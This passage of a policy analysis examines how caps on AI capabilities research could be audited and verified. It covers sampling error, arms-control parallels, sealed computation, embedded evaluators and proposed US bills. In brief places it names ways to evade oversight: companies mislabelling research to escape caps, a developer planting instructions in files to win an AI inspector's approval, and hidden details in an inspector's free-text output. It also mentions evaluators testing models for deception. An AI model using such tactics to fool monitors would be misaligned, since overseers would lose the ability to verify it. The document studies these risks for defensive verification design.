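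Customers' conversations are hard to classify because their classification can change. When the coding assistant repairs a customer's program in January, the job counts as serving a customer. If the developer adds the conversation to a training set in June, the job has contributed to capabilities research, and January's report was wrong. Auditors would have to revise old reports or count the compute in the month when the training took place. The AI Futures Project's August proposal has a blunter solution, in which companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. That rule would be easier for auditors to apply, but developers would lose examples of how their products fail in real use.

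An AI research agent sold to outsiders is the hardest case. Training the agent counts against the seller's allowance, but running it for customers doesn't, because that is external inference, even if a customer uses the agent to design a better training method. If the customer is another frontier developer, auditors could count the purchased inference as that company's own research, but nobody would count it if the customer is a university or a start-up outside the rule. Counting it against the seller would close this gap, but the seller would then need to know what its customers were doing, including those whose conversations it has promised not to keep. The seller would also have a reason to refuse scientists and small companies, which would undermine the wide access that Westover and Sheffield want to preserve.

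### How large would the errors be?

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, includes compute allocation among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Dean and Larsen are more cautious, arguing that their own basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to get round it.

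The random sample works well against large errors. In the example after reallocation, research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 11% of the company's compute. Suppose that one of those 11 points is mislabelled capabilities research. If the 30 projects are chosen in proportion to the compute they used, the sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a tenth of a point is mislabelled, the chance falls to 24% for one report, but rises to 99.9% over a year of fortnightly reports.

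But reviewers also have to recognise mislabelled work when they see it. If they do so only half the time, the 94% falls to about 75%. The sample also excludes work that the company has reported as serving customers, which uses more than four times as much compute in the example, so auditors would need to check that work separately.

Dean and Larsen worry most about research that a company does on somebody else's computers and about capabilities research labeled as something else. Both can grow without anyone deliberately lying, as teams learn which descriptions keep their projects outside the cap. They therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company does neither. Executives might also deceive the auditors, or staff might deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier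 AI, and then move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect this would lead chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves.

With additional auditing measures, Dean and Larsen believe they could limit the error to about 6% even under strong adversarial pressure. In summarising that argument they don't specify what the 6% is a share of, and for a 15% cap the choice matters:

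| If the error is 6% of | A company that reports 15% could really be using |
|---|---|
| All its compute | 21% |
| The 85% it reports as other uses | 20.1% |
| The 15% it reports as capabilities research | 15.9% |

A company could do 40% more capabilities research than the rule allows on the first reading, but only 6% more on the last. The first is probably the safer assumption, because the disclosures express everything else as a share of total compute. On that assumption, a regulator would have to set the limit at 9% to be confident that the true share stayed below 15%.

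An error of fixed size also matters more under a stricter rule. The same six-point error would let a company under a 5% cap use 11%, more than double its allowance. Audits would therefore have to become more accurate as governments tightened the limit.

Leicht (2026), who writes about the politics of AI, comments on the competing proposals in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He agrees that limits on compute are easy to measure and easy to agree to, but thinks they "seem fairly easy to game". He would combine them in sequence with safety standards that a company must meet before it continues, and with direct limits on how far capabilities may advance at a time.

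### How much time would a cap buy?

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They published the proposal quickly because they thought it was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail. Lifland rates his confidence in the general case for disclosures as "medium".

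A year may seem short for such a deep cut in research compute. One likely reason is that the cap is a percentage, and AI companies are growing fast. If a company's compute grows 2.8-fold a year, the time until 15% of its fleet equals the 66% it used before the cap is

t = ln(66/15) / ln(2.8) ≈ 1.4 years,

or about 17 months. After that, the company would have more research compute than it had before the rule began. If the auditing error let it use 21%, it would reach that point after about 13 months. If the error let it use 15.9%, the difference would be less than a month. Larger companies would also be allowed more research than smaller ones, and any company could increase its allowance by buying chips to serve more customers. A cap in chip-hours would avoid both effects, but it would freeze the present sizes of the competitors' research programmes unless regulators gave all of them the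 same limit.

The growth rate in this calculation comes from ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026), which adapts the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about research taste. The original model assumes that AI systems' taste improves quickly. ronbodkin divides taste into two skills: judging whether a gain in a small experiment will carry over to a large run, and judging whether a gain on some measure is a real improvement. Slower progress in the second skill alone moves the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is larger than the delay Dean and Larsen expect from their cap. It doesn't refute their estimate, which compares two versions of one forecast. But a cap that began in January 2027 would have about five months to work before the milestone on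 the first forecast and about two years on the second.

The case for limiting research as well as large runs is somewhat firmer. Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. The result fits the argument about software overhang.

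Extra compute for safety research may not need to come from capabilities research. In Gan's model, a regulator can also take it from customers. If AI development at full speed would bring a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers that to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. But Gan gives every capability milestone a deadline, so the model doesn't cover the very long delays that the AI Futures Project wants. Anyone who thinks safety research needs many years would reject that constraint.

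A permanent cap also restricts development when the danger may still be low. IFP instead proposes a conditional rule. Governments would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that activity to serving customers, building applications or research on making automation safer. This would leave ordinary development unrestricted for longer, but auditors would have to recognise the specified activities and measure them soon enough for the company to respond. The company would still need a log of its compute to show that it had moved the resources.

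### If the parties are rival states

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that states' ability to reach an agreement may depend on how well each can verify the others' compliance. Within one country, the disclosures are credible in large part because the government can punish companies for false reports, protect whistleblowers and choose the auditors. No authority has those powers over both the United States and China, and the AI Futures Project expects the two to find it harder to agree on auditors than a single government would find it to choose them.

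International rules would also need stronger technical checks than domestic ones. The group thinks auditors embedded in the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for domestic rules. But a state could tamper with its own datacentres or with the supply of equipment, so for international rules the group wants hardware such as network taps to confirm what the logs record. Auditors would need more access, and undeclared chips would be a greater concern.

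Disagreements about borderline cases would become diplomatic disputes. Each government would have a reason to classify its own companies' work as harmless and the other side's as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield's third requirement, that reasonable experts largely agree, would be much harder to meet if the experts worked for rival governments. States might therefore prefer the simpler definition, which has no exemptions for narrow safety or product work, even though it would cover more harmless projects.

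A compute cap is also easy to reverse. A company that has moved chips from research to customers could quickly move them back if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project warns that this could lead to very fast AI progress, so it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side's chips would be at risk.

The possible gain is larger, however. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so a domestic rule can provide roughly that much time unless China slows down too. An international agreement could provide years or even decades. Over that long, an error that would be tolerable in a domestic rule could give one country a strategic advantage. If two countries had equal numbers of chips and one kept to 15% while the other secretly used 21%, the second would do seven years' worth of permitted research in five. With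 an error of 6% of the reported research, it would do about five years and four months' worth.

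## How much would an inspector have to see, and who would allow it?

An inspector who counts chip-hours at the coding assistant's developer learns how many chips the developer has and how heavily it has used them. Rivals can already estimate both roughly from satellite images and power use. To judge what the run was for, the inspector would have to read the training data, the graders and the research plans, all of which would be very valuable to a competitor. Copying the 35,000 practice tasks would save a rival between $7 million and $70 million at the prices suppliers charge. A method that halved the compute needed for a run of this size would save the rival about $200 million, at $2 per chip-hour.

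### Why states refuse inspections

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when both sides would save money by doing so, because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it.

They model one state that may arm in secret and another that may monitor it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret if

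[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that cheating produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the most the state can lose if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 10, k is 1 and λ is 10%. If G is 40, τ has to be at least 22%. If G is 100, τ has to be at least 89%. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive would put G very high and want near-certain detection before it trusted a rival.

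Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. Above it, the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum lies below the maximum. If inspectors could learn nothing except whether the other side was complying, some workable level of monitoring would always exist.

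The gap between what inspectors need to see and what a state would allow depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium with a ban on turning them into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. Weapons work is small and quick, could take place at many military bases, and is easy to disguise as testing of conventional explosives, so inspectors would need far more intrusive access. Judging the purpose of a training run is like verifying the ban on weapons work, while counting compute is like verifying the ban on production. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor without the other's help.

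*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies that have both civilian and military uses by how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. The first determines how much inspectors need to see, and the second how many unrelated secrets they will come across. Both make frontier AI difficult to inspect. A coding assistant has the same weights whoever uses it, and the chips that run it may also be handling work for banks and ministries.

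### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

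If 70 unexplained tremors had occurred in a year and one had been a test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have had about a 4% chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 10% chance with seven. Seismologists could have improved those odds by ranking the tremors, but they couldn't have determined what odds were good enough. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed that August left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

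Daley applies the episode to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of compute and allow monitoring of it. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for closer access if they didn't match. He thinks four familiar problems would make each other worse. Getting more assurance would expose more secrets, and protecting those secrets would leave doubt. Better AI analysis would catch more violations, but it would also let the other side infer more from the same records. Domestic opponents would use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

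The third problem makes it hard to decide what is safe to hand over. A log of job lengths and chip counts might look harmless to negotiators in 2027, but two years later a model might be able to reconstruct a developer's training method from it.

Daley's agreement would provide warning without limiting capability, so each side could go on developing AI. He considers it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected its lead to be decisive would lose by giving warning, and no monitoring technology would change that.

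### Getting an answer without the files

Several proposals would let an inspector learn the answer to a question without seeing the evidence behind it. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments to do this for nuclear material. A detector would examine a sealed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether the plutonium inside exceeded an agreed mass and had the composition used in weapons. Such a detector was possible because weapons-grade plutonium has a physical definition.

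"Is this run commercial?" has no definition that a program can compute, so negotiators would first have to replace it with a test that does. They might choose "no more than 5% of post-training compute went to tasks whose grader trains a language model". The coding assistant would fail because its share was 12%, even though its developer declared it honestly. A developer planning automated AI research could pass by leaving those tasks out. The inspector would learn only whether the run passed the substitute test, however well the secrecy works.

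One proposal is a data centre that both sides trust. The developer loads its files into a sealed facility, where a program that both sides have read examines them and outputs only "yes" or "no". This suits questions that can be answered by counting or testing, such as whether internal research logs exceed 0.01% of the training tokens, whether every grader is on an approved list, or whether a checkpoint scores below a ceiling. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the United States build a "fully verifiable data center" and fund verification research through its defence and science agencies.

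A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty well-chosen questions of the form "Does the model have more than 500 billion weights?" can pick out one value from about a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the whole list of questions in advance. A "no" also comes without a reason, so if a bug in the program caused it, an honest developer might have to open its files to prove its innocence.

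Zero-knowledge proofs need no shared building. The developer publishes hashes of its weights and data, then computes a short proof that they satisfy an agreed mathematical statement. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the files. It could show that the model behind one hash came from training on the data behind another, using no more than a given number of steps. It could also show that an agreed classifier had labelled fewer than 1% of the documents as AI research, though this would guarantee only that the classifier ran correctly, not that its labels were right.

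The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof, which for now limits the method to small claims about small models. Sun and colleagues' *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, a job that the same chip would normally do in about a second. Training is harder to prove. Abbaszadeh and colleagues' Kaizen system, also from 2024, took 15 minutes to prove a single update to an image classifier with 10 million weights, 40,000 times smaller than the coding assistant. Even if proving a training run took only a thousand times as much computation as the training itself, proving the coding assistant's whole run would occupy 1.7 million H100s for about 14 years, and proving a 3% sample would occupy them for five months.

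An AI inspector could answer questions that nobody can write as a formula, such as "Does any plan in these files describe using the assistant to choose training experiments?" Both sides would agree on the model and check its hash. The inspector would read everything inside a sealed facility and return a verdict, and the operators would then wipe the machine. Rahaman and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024 for markets in information, where a buyer's AI agent reads a document, decides whether it is worth the price, and forgets it if the buyer declines. Wiping the machine would also limit the inference problem that Daley describes, because it would erase whatever the inspector had worked out about the developer's methods.

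How much an AI inspector could be allowed to see depends on how much it may write before it is deleted. A page of free text could contain hidden details of a training method, so the inspector would have to choose its verdict from a short fixed list. The developer might also plant instructions in its files to get the model's approval. Neither government would readily trust a model that the other had trained.

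Errors would also be hard to resolve. Suppose the inspector flags 90% of prohibited runs and 5% of commercial ones, and that one run in ten is prohibited. A flagged run would then have a 67% chance of being prohibited. A government would want to see the reasons for the flag before acting on it, but the operators would already have erased them.

### Asking the people who planned the run

Plans and testimony are more direct evidence of intention than weights are. Suppose a manager at the coding assistant's developer wrote that the company should buy the 500 training-script tasks so that agents could take over tuning the next model. If inspectors find such a memo in 40% of prohibited runs and 1% of commercial ones, finding one would raise the chance that the run is prohibited from 10% to 82%. Finding none would lower it only to about 6%. A company that expected inspectors would also put less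 in writing.

Interviews can partly make up for that. Inspectors could separately question the person who ordered the tasks, the person who wrote the graders and the person who approved the budget, then compare their answers with the dates on invoices and job logs. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR was assessing risk rather than commercial purpose, but inspectors could use the same methods to check purpose.

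Whistleblowers help only if someone who knows about a prohibited project decides to report it, which is less likely when fewer people know. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report is 64%. With five people, it is about 10%. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. His defection led to one of the most valuable disclosures in the history of arms inspection, but inspectors could not have planned for it.

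The law can make reports a little more likely. California's SB 53 gives special protection to AI company staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds research environments may know more about what a model is for but fall outside this group.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-part plan for pacing AI. The first step was embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic already published reports hundreds of pages long, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Companies that signed the White House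 Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. They could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development, and many risks depend on how the company monitors and uses a model internally. An inspector trying to determine a training run's purpose has the same reason to work inside the company, since that is where it would use its coding assistant for research.

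Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

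A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners:

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
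| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Nobody has asked any of the evaluators to decide whether a run is commercial, but the material on offer includes much of what they would need to decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of this material, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, technical documents and conversations with the engineers responsible.

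Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. This approach would suit questions of purpose quite well. For example, the coding assistant's developer might claim that it has set aside no compute for research agents running the new model before June. An evaluator with access to budgets, plans and job logs could look for evidence against that claim. A vaguer claim, such as "this is a commercial run", would give the evaluator little to test.

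Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions.

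An attestation makes OpenAI responsible for the statement, which is useful if the statement later proves false. It is less useful when an employee has contradicted the company's account, because the company decides whether the public hears about the disagreement in the employee's words.

The larger complaint has been about scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce, whose staff spend six weeks on site, also said that it did not have employee-level access. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but he thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Narrow scope would hinder judgments of purpose more than redactions would. An evaluator who saw everything about the coding assistant's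 run and nothing else could miss a research project elsewhere in the company that would use the finished weights.

### What Congress might require

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and three bills before Congress would create legal requirements. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would examine the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
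| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators embedded in the companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities or the inputs to development may grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

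The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing purpose. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would also test models before companies deployed them internally. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. The White House has moved faster on a narrower requirement, giving frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

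Any of these schemes would need inspectors who can read a grader and recognise AI research in it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, note that international weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A good inspector would therefore get offers from the industry, and a developer has reason to worry about showing its methods to someone who may soon join a competitor. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

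### When staff cannot speak freely

American companies are letting in evaluators they chose themselves. Whether a rival government could send inspectors is a separate question, though governments have allowed this at missile factories. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But these inspectors only had to monitor what left the factory and didn't need to read its research plans.

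Interviews are much less reliable in a country that punishes people for talking. In late 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, reported in March 2003 that they had asked 38 people for private interviews and that ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He thought it was hard to rule out undue influence on interviews held inside Iraq.

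Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so a scientist who denied that they were running was telling the truth. But outsiders couldn't give the denial much weight, because a frightened scientist would have said the same thing if the programmes were still running. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

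The same would apply to Chinese AI laboratories, and to some American ones. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work and keep its secrets. An American engineer on a classified project could go to prison for describing it to a foreign inspector. If the yearly chance that a given person reports a project falls from 2% to 0.1%, the yearly chance that at least one of 50 people reports it falls from 64% to 5%.

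Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a country less when its press is free and civilian firms own the sites, since outsiders already know much of what inspectors would see. A closed state has more to lose from each visit, and inspectors can rely less on its employees' answers. Between the United States and China, inspectors would probably have to rely mostly on chip counts, taps and sealed computation, which reveal the least about intent.

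States sometimes accept more inspection than their rivals expect. In a later book, Vaynman finds that political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible, and that states which had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on intensive verification. The Soviet Union agreed to the inspectors at Votkinsk less than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.
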